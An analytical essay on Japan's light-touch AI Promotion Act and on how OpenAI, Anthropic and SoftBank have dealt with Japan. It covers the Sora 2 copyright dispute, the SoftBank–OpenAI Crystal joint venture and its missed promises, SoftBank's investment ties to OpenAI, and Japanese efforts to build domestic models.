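Article 7 of Japan's AI Promotion Act says that businesses "must cooperate", according to the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* instead describes a non-binding duty to "endeavor to cooperate" with the government, a phrase the official text uses for universities and research institutes. The duty on businesses is therefore worded more strongly than the Forum suggests, although without penalties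 the difference may not matter much.

The government's main tool is publicity. JST (2025), carrying a Kyodo report, says that officials can warn the public about misuse, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says they can disclose who the malicious actors are. The law's text does not mention naming companies, but it allows the government to "provide information" and take "other necessary measures", which is broad enough to include naming them. Publicity could still deter companies in Japan, where they value their reputations highly.

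Companies are subject to privacy and copyright law as well as the AI law, and Japan can be strict with technology companies. Mok and Tong's *Japan's Pragmatic Model for AI Governance* cites the country's rules for app stores, browsers and search engines with more than 40 million users, under which fines can reach 20% of Japanese sales, or 30% for repeat offences.

### Do light rules attract laboratories?

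The Future of Privacy Forum thinks that Japan's strategy probably aims to draw investment by burdening companies less than other countries do. For that strategy to benefit Japan, all of the following must be true:

1. Japan's rules for AI companies are lighter than those of competing countries.
2. Laboratories care enough about this to change where they set up.
3. A laboratory's presence gives Japan something it would not get by buying the same services from abroad.
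4. These gains outweigh the harm that stricter rules would have prevented.

Japan's AI law is clearly lighter than the two laws with which the Forum compares it.

| | Japan | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties on companies | Cooperate with government measures | Manage risks and ensure human oversight of "high-impact" systems; tell users when they are dealing with generative AI | Avoid banned uses; meet strict requirements for high-risk systems and separate ones for general-purpose models |
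| Maximum fine | None | 30 million won (about $21,000) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

The evidence that laboratories choose countries for their light rules is much weaker. OpenAI announced its first office abroad, in London, in June 2023 and its second, in Dublin, that September. Ireland is in the European Union, which was then well on its way to passing the strictest AI law of the three. Strict rules can be a reason to open an office, because a company with its main European base in Ireland deals mostly with one data protection authority instead of many. OpenAI could see why this might be useful after Italy's order against ChatGPT that spring.

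OpenAI similarly opened an office in Seoul in September 2025, after South Korea had passed a general AI law but before it took effect in January 2026. *OpenAI opens South Korea office, sees more partnerships despite sovereign AI drive* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played down worries about the delay in writing the detailed rules and talked about partnership with the government. But Korea's small fines would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size, so Dublin is the better test.

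The timing of the Tokyo office doesn't support the argument either. OpenAI opened it in April 2024, after the LDP had recommended regulating large models and a month before the government paper made the same recommendation. Anyone following Japanese policy that spring would have expected more rules. OpenAI gave other reasons for choosing Tokyo, including Japan's technological culture.

Japan had relied on non-binding rules since 2019, yet the Forum cites a Stanford ranking that put it only 12th in the world for private investment in AI. Light rules were evidently not enough to attract much private investment, and the Forum itself says that data, computing power, talent and the ease of doing business also matter.

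Office locations are an imperfect test of whether light rules attract AI companies, because a company can sell from one city and train its models in another. Light rules may have more influence on where companies build data centres or which countries get new products first. But OpenAI's choice of offices suggests that it goes where it expects customers and useful governments, then deals with the rules there. The Japanese government still aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", according to the AI plan its Cabinet Office (2026) published in July.

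### Amodei in Tokyo, October 2025

Amodei's visit produced a form of oversight that exists, though it is more modest than the agency Altman proposed. Amodei met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on 29 October 2025, eight days after she took office. The official record, *Courtesy Call from Anthropic CEO Amodei* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025), confirms the meeting but does not include what they said. He also addressed an LDP committee on digital policy, as Altman had addressed the party's AI team in 2023.

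That week, Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies how to test AI systems. According to Anthropic, the two will work together on evaluation methods and monitor trends in the field. The company also has formal agreements with the American institute and works with the British one, and those two jointly tested its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in 2024. In announcing the Japanese memorandum, Anthropic mentioned no such test and no duty to submit models before release. Still, an atomic-style agency would lack shared ways to measure what a model can do, so this work could matter later even though it binds nobody now.

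Anthropic also joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which supports the voluntary G7 framework. Amodei's published remarks were about the purpose of technology. He said that technology and human progress "advance together", and called this a Japanese idea at the heart of his company. Open coverage of the visit does not include any comments he made to Nikkei about regulation, so it is unclear whether he pressed for stricter rules in Japan.

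### Sora 2 and copyright

The sharpest dispute between Japan's government and an AI company in these years was over the use of anime characters in AI-generated videos. OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes video with sound from written instructions, on 30 September 2025. Altman was in Tokyo the next day to present policy proposals to the government, and Axis recorded him discussing creativity with two Japanese artists who were trying out Sora 2. Within days, users had filled the Sora app with videos of popular anime characters, made without permission.

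*Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (Jiji Press, 2025) reports that the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on Monday 6 October to prevent copyright infringement. Japanese law has allowed developers to train AI on copyrighted works in most circumstances since 2019, so the government's complaint was about the generated videos. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, revealed the request that Friday and said the government would take into account "the situation of businesses that use AI".

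Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, was more specific. He said on a television programme that the government had asked OpenAI to change from an opt-out system to an opt-in one, The Japan Times reported. Under an opt-out system, the app can use a character until its owner objects, so a small studio has to find out that the app exists, watch for its characters and file requests, and by then the videos may have spread. The main difference with opt-in is that the work shifts to OpenAI, which has to get permission before the app can use a character, so owners are protected even if they do nothing.

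Taira also wanted a way to compensate owners and a way for them to have videos deleted. He said OpenAI had complied with the deletion request. This was the easiest of his requests to grant, because deleting videos after a complaint is compatible with an opt-out system and leaves the burden on the owner.

OpenAI went partway towards meeting the larger request. In a blog post on 3 October, Altman promised owners more detailed control over their characters, "similar to" opt-in, and said that the company would try sharing revenue with them. He singled out Japan's creative output for praise. The post came three days before the Cabinet Office's request, so that request cannot have caused the promise, though the wider backlash probably did. The result was mixed for Japan's light-touch approach. The government got a quick hearing without threatening a fine, but OpenAI had launched first and negotiated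 afterwards, and the owners of the characters were harmed in the meantime.

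## Japan as customer, partner or developer

In April 2023 Altman told LDP lawmakers that he hoped Japan would help adopt AI and make rules for it. Going by Reuters' account, he said nothing about Japan building it. Company leaders have since described three roles for Japan in the industry. As a customer, Japan pays to use models that foreign laboratories own. As a partner, it has companies that adapt and sell those models and keep some of the revenue. As a developer, it trains its own models. Customers and partners both depend on the model's owner, who can raise the price or stop supplying it. A developer avoids that dependence but has to pay for the training.

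### The market

OpenAI announced its Tokyo office on 14 April 2024, two weeks after Nikkei reported the plan. According to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Opens First Asian Hub in Tokyo, Japan*, Nikkei expected the office to support customers, offer services to companies and join talks on AI regulation. OpenAI's announcement suggests that sales was the priority. It said Tadao Nagasaki, the local president, would lead "commercial and market engagement", and it listed teams for policy, sales, communications and operations, but none for research.

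OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 for Japanese at the same time, a year after Altman promised to improve its models in the language. It said this version translated and summarised Japanese better, cost less and ran up to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and OpenAI charges by the token, so a model that needs fewer tokens for the same sentence is faster and cheaper. Speak, an app for learning English, got explanations 2.8 times as fast and cut its token costs by 47%. Speak's results support the speed claim for one customer, but OpenAI gave no test scores to support its claim of better translation.

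OpenAI's first business customers in Japan included Daikin, Rakuten and Toyota Connected. The city of Yokosuka had given ChatGPT to almost all its employees, and OpenAI wrote that 80% reported higher productivity. People can badly misjudge their own productivity, so this mainly shows that they liked the tool.

In Tokyo on 9 September 2025, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Weekly BCN that OpenAI's consumer business in Japan had grown fourfold in a year and that its business with companies there was its second largest, after the United States. He gave no revenue or user numbers for Japan, so it is unclear how large the consumer business was a year earlier. He also said that many companies were still learning how to adopt AI.

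Weekly BCN, which resellers read, reported that OpenAI wanted more partners. Lightcap talked with Nozomu Tsunoda, whose company LegalOn Technologies already had an alliance with OpenAI. The moderator, an OpenAI Japan employee, said that the market needed many partners. Lightcap said that new ones had to have good security and contribute to the models' performance, among other things. Few ordinary resellers can help improve a model, so he probably wanted companies with their own data or expertise.

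### What SoftBank and OpenAI promised

OpenAI's most ambitious partnership in Japan is with SoftBank. On 3 February 2025 the two companies announced Cristal intelligence, an AI service for large companies, and SB OpenAI Japan, a joint venture to sell it. SoftBank Group (2025) said Cristal would connect to a company's systems and data, and its agents would write financial reports, draft documents and handle customers' questions. In SoftBank Corp. (2025), Miyakawa compared ChatGPT to a car that assists its driver and Cristal to one that drives itself.

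OpenAI would supply the venture's technology, and SoftBank would send about 1,000 engineers and salespeople. OpenAI owns half of the venture, and a holding company owns the other half. SoftBank Corp. owns 51% of the holding company and SoftBank Group owns 49% (SoftBank Group, 2025). If profits follow ownership, OpenAI gets 50% of them, SoftBank Corp. 25.5% and SoftBank Group 24.5%. OpenAI presumably also earns money by selling its technology to the venture.

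SoftBank would be the first customer. SoftBank Group pledged to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for its own companies, and SoftBank Corp. planned to automate more than 100 million workflows. SoftBank Corp. did not define a workflow, and the number makes sense only if the workflows are very small tasks.

The $3 billion pledge was less firm than it sounded. A week after the announcement, Miyakawa said in SoftBank Corp.'s *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q3 FY2024* (2025) that his company would pay only for what it used and had "everything to gain and nothing to lose". That was true of SoftBank Corp. because its parent, SoftBank Group, carried the risk. Yoshimitsu Goto, the group's chief financial officer, said in its *FY24Q3 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025) that it would cover whatever its companies left unused. One analyst calculated that if SoftBank Corp. used 100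 billion yen's worth, the parent could lose the other 350 billion. Goto answered that the service was not yet final and that payments would start only after it launched, so the pledge had no start date.

Some of the money might also come back to SoftBank. Miyakawa said the companies were discussing whether the payments should go to the venture, and SoftBank owns half of it.

The plan for customers' data was vague too. Clients would be able to fine-tune the AI (train an existing model further on their own data) in a secure environment. In a footnote, the companies excluded confidential and personal information "used in communications" from training, and said they would "explore efforts" to keep customer data on servers in Japan. In the announcements of November 2025 and February 2026, SoftBank wrote about connecting AI to a company's data and no longer mentioned training on it. Connecting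 AI to the data without training on it would be safer, because it is much easier to cut off a model's access to a database than to remove what the model has learned from it.

### What they delivered

By the time the venture launched on 5 November 2025, it had been renamed SB OAI Japan and Cristal had become Crystal. In February Miyakawa had called Cristal an "autonomous AI on a whole different level" from earlier generative AI, but in November SoftBank described it as a package of OpenAI's latest products with installation and integration services. SoftBank Corp. said in *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier," SB OAI Japan and SoftBank Corp* (2026) that Crystal would use Frontier, a platform for building and managing agents that OpenAI had announced the day before.

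Crystal changed from a new kind of AI to OpenAI's general tools plus engineers to install them. This may be what Japanese companies need, since connecting AI to old systems is difficult. But it makes SoftBank's exclusive right to sell Crystal in Japan less valuable, because NTT Data could offer much the same products with its own engineers. NTT Data had said in April 2025 that it was OpenAI's first sales agent in Japan, according to Weekly BCN.

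The schedule slipped. On the earnings call for April to June 2025, Goto told SoftBank Group's investors that the project had "only just begun". In November, SoftBank Corp. was testing an early prototype internally, according to its *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q2 FY2025* (2025).

| Promise in February 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Set up the venture within six months | It launched after nine months |
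| Start selling to other companies by March 2026 | SoftBank was still testing in February 2026 and now aimed for a rollout "within 2026" |
| Assign about 1,000 staff | In November 2025 SoftBank hoped to have a sales organisation of that size within a year |
| Spend $3 billion a year | Open sources give no figure for actual payments |
| Automate over 100 million workflows at SoftBank Corp. | Open sources give no count; by November 2025 SoftBank's staff had made about 2.5 million customised versions of ChatGPT |

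The venture's first widely available product was a security service called Patching as a Service. Son introduced it on 16 June 2026 to about 200 people from 150 large companies, telling them that SoftBank had a duty to defend Japan's critical infrastructure. The service uses OpenAI's technology to look for flaws in a company's software, and SoftBank Corp. then helps plan the repairs. SoftBank Corp.'s *The SoftBank Group and OpenAI Team Up to Safeguard Japan’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a trial on about 700 of the company's own systems found 10,500 flaws (15 per system), about 4,000 of them urgent. The account omits how many were false alarms and how many SoftBank has fixed, so it is hard to tell how much safer the company became.

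Altman called Japan "an important country for this work" in a video message to the event. In July SoftBank opened the service to 3,000 companies, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026* (2026), though probably far fewer have bought it. SoftBank Corp. (2026) puts the team deploying it at 1,000 people, the same number as the staff planned for the venture, though they may not be the same people.

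SoftBank left Crystal out of that August summary. In May, its finance executives had told investors that services including Crystal would contribute fully to earnings only from the year starting in April 2027, and that they had counted Crystal "relatively conservatively" (SoftBank Corp., *Main Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing for FY2025*, 2026). SoftBank may have begun selling Crystal since August, but its financial plan doesn't seem to depend much on it.

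### SoftBank's other ties to OpenAI

SoftBank's investment in OpenAI is far larger than its spending as a customer. In December 2025 it invested $22.5 billion, which raised its stake to about 11% (SoftBank Group, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). Two months later it agreed to invest another $30 billion in three instalments, which would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13% (SoftBank Group, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). It borrowed all the money for the July instalment (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026).

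Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral* reports that at the end of September 2026, before the last instalment, SoftBank valued its stake at $99.6 billion, against a cost of $54.6 billion. The paper gain of $45 billion equals 15 years of the spending SoftBank pledged for OpenAI's products, at $3 billion a year. A 3% rise in the value of the stake would make up for wasting a full year of that spending. SoftBank therefore has a reason to be a generous customer, because its purchases add to the sales that support OpenAI's share price.

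The ties could also hurt SoftBank. It has a $10 billion loan whose terms depend on the value of OpenAI's shares, and a large fall in that value could force it to put up more cash or repay early. OpenAI is also the tenant of SoftBank-backed data centres in Texas and Ohio. If OpenAI got into trouble, SoftBank could lose much of its investment and a major tenant just as borrowing became harder.

The main consequence for Japanese companies is that SoftBank isn't a neutral adviser on which AI to buy. Miyakawa responds that SoftBank Corp. sells Microsoft's and Google's AI as well as OpenAI's, and picks whatever suits the customer. That gives customers a real choice, but OpenAI is the only one of the three suppliers in which SoftBank owns a large stake.

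### Models made in Japan

In its 2023 white paper, the LDP advised Japan to build on foreign models and to fund domestic ones. SoftBank Corp. does both. Its subsidiary SB Intuitions makes a Japanese language model called Sarashina. Asked in February 2025 whether OpenAI would now take priority, Miyakawa said his company would continue to develop its own models and had "a tremendous amount to learn" from OpenAI.

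By November he had settled on different uses for them. OpenAI's models would handle work that needed "academic-level intelligence", and a small version of Sarashina could handle tasks such as answering questions at call centres. This split makes commercial sense because a small model is cheaper to run, but it leaves the most demanding, and probably the most profitable, work to the foreign supplier. Miyakawa said he planned to improve SoftBank's models, but the company had about 10,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, and he called this small by American standards.

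The government has since put much more money into domestic AI. It will provide up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years for a model from a SoftBank-led consortium, according to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026). The first year's share is 387.3 billion yen, and later payments depend on progress. The government aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese AI and strengthen Japanese manufacturing.

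The consortium appears to be the group behind Noetra, a company with 44 corporate investors. In July 2026 Noetra, Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda announced that they were starting full-scale work on a Japanese model for robots and other machines (ケータイ Watch, *Noetraら、フィジカルAIに向けて国産AI開発を本格始動 ソフトバンクら44社が出資*, 2026). Robots are a sensible choice for Japan because it has large manufacturers with machines and factory data, whereas in general-purpose chatbots Japan would start well behind OpenAI.

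The first year's funding is about $2.4 billion, less than SoftBank alone pledged to spend each year on OpenAI's products. SoftBank is leading Japan's effort to build its own model, but its investment in OpenAI, an American competitor, is more than ten times the whole five-year programme. The comparison is a little unfair, because the government can't sell a research grant the way SoftBank can sell its shares.

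### What OpenAI asked Japan to pay for

*AI in Japan* (October 2025), which OpenAI called an economic blueprint, sets out what the company thinks Japan should do. Most of OpenAI's requests fit Japan's role as a customer or a partner.

| Request | Who would bear the cost | Who would gain most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies and tax breaks for data centres in rural areas and for renewable power | The government, partly through bonds for its green transition | Owners of data centres, such as SoftBank, and the AI companies that rent them |
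| A bigger domestic chip industry, with sales above 15 trillion yen by 2030 | The government and chipmakers | Chipmakers in Japan |
| AI teaching in schools and retraining for adults | The government and employers | Pupils and workers, and companies that sell AI for education |
| Continued flexible copyright rules | Owners of creative work, if AI companies use it without paying | Anyone who trains models, Japanese or foreign |

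OpenAI proposed partnerships between domestic and foreign companies rather than asking Japan to fund Japanese models, arguing that no single country can develop AI alone. It also has a commercial interest in education. In the blueprint, it promotes ChatGPT Edu and says that more than three quarters of ChatGPT's users in Japan are under 25.

In the blueprint's defence, Japanese developers would benefit from most of it. They need computing power more than almost anything else, and flexible copyright rules would help them as much as they would help OpenAI. Miyakawa planned to use SoftBank's data centre in Sakai, near Osaka, to train its own models and to rent space to others, possibly including the Stargate project. Whether subsidies for such a site help Japan as a developer therefore depends on who gets the capacity, and OpenAI did not propose reserving any for Japanese developers.

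The economic case for the spending is weaker than it looks. OpenAI cites one estimate that AI could add a cumulative 140 trillion yen to Japan's GDP and another that generative AI could raise real GDP by 16.2%. It compares the first figure with South Korea's GDP, although one is a cumulative gain and the other is a single year's output. More importantly, both estimates are of gains from using AI, and a company in Japan can use AI that runs in a data centre abroad. OpenAI writes that small manufacturers can use AI through the cloud without a large initial investment. The estimates are a good reason to teach people to use AI, but they are little help in deciding how much the government should pay for data centres.

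### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Japanese companies worry about depending on foreign AI, and SoftBank sells services that address this worry. SoftBank Corp. said in its *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026) that demand for "sovereign" AI was growing because customers were concerned about sending data across borders. In April 2026, SoftBank Corp. (2026) announced services for companies and local governments with this concern. The services would use Sarashina in SoftBank's own data centres and start in June.

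Keeping data in Japan solves only part of the problem. If an OpenAI model runs on a server in Osaka, foreign courts and spies may find the data harder to reach, but OpenAI still owns the model and sets its price. Even the Sarashina services run on a cloud platform from the American company Oracle. Miyakawa acknowledged this in November 2025, when he said that SoftBank's cloud with Oracle would give customers control over data and operations, and that the company still hoped to secure "technological sovereignty".

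SoftBank's other protection is to offer several models, so customers can switch if one supplier raises its prices. This works for simple uses such as summarising documents. It works much less well for a service like Crystal, which becomes useful by connecting to all of a company's systems. Such a service needs a lot of customisation, as Altman had warned, and a customer that changed supplier would have to pay for much of it again.
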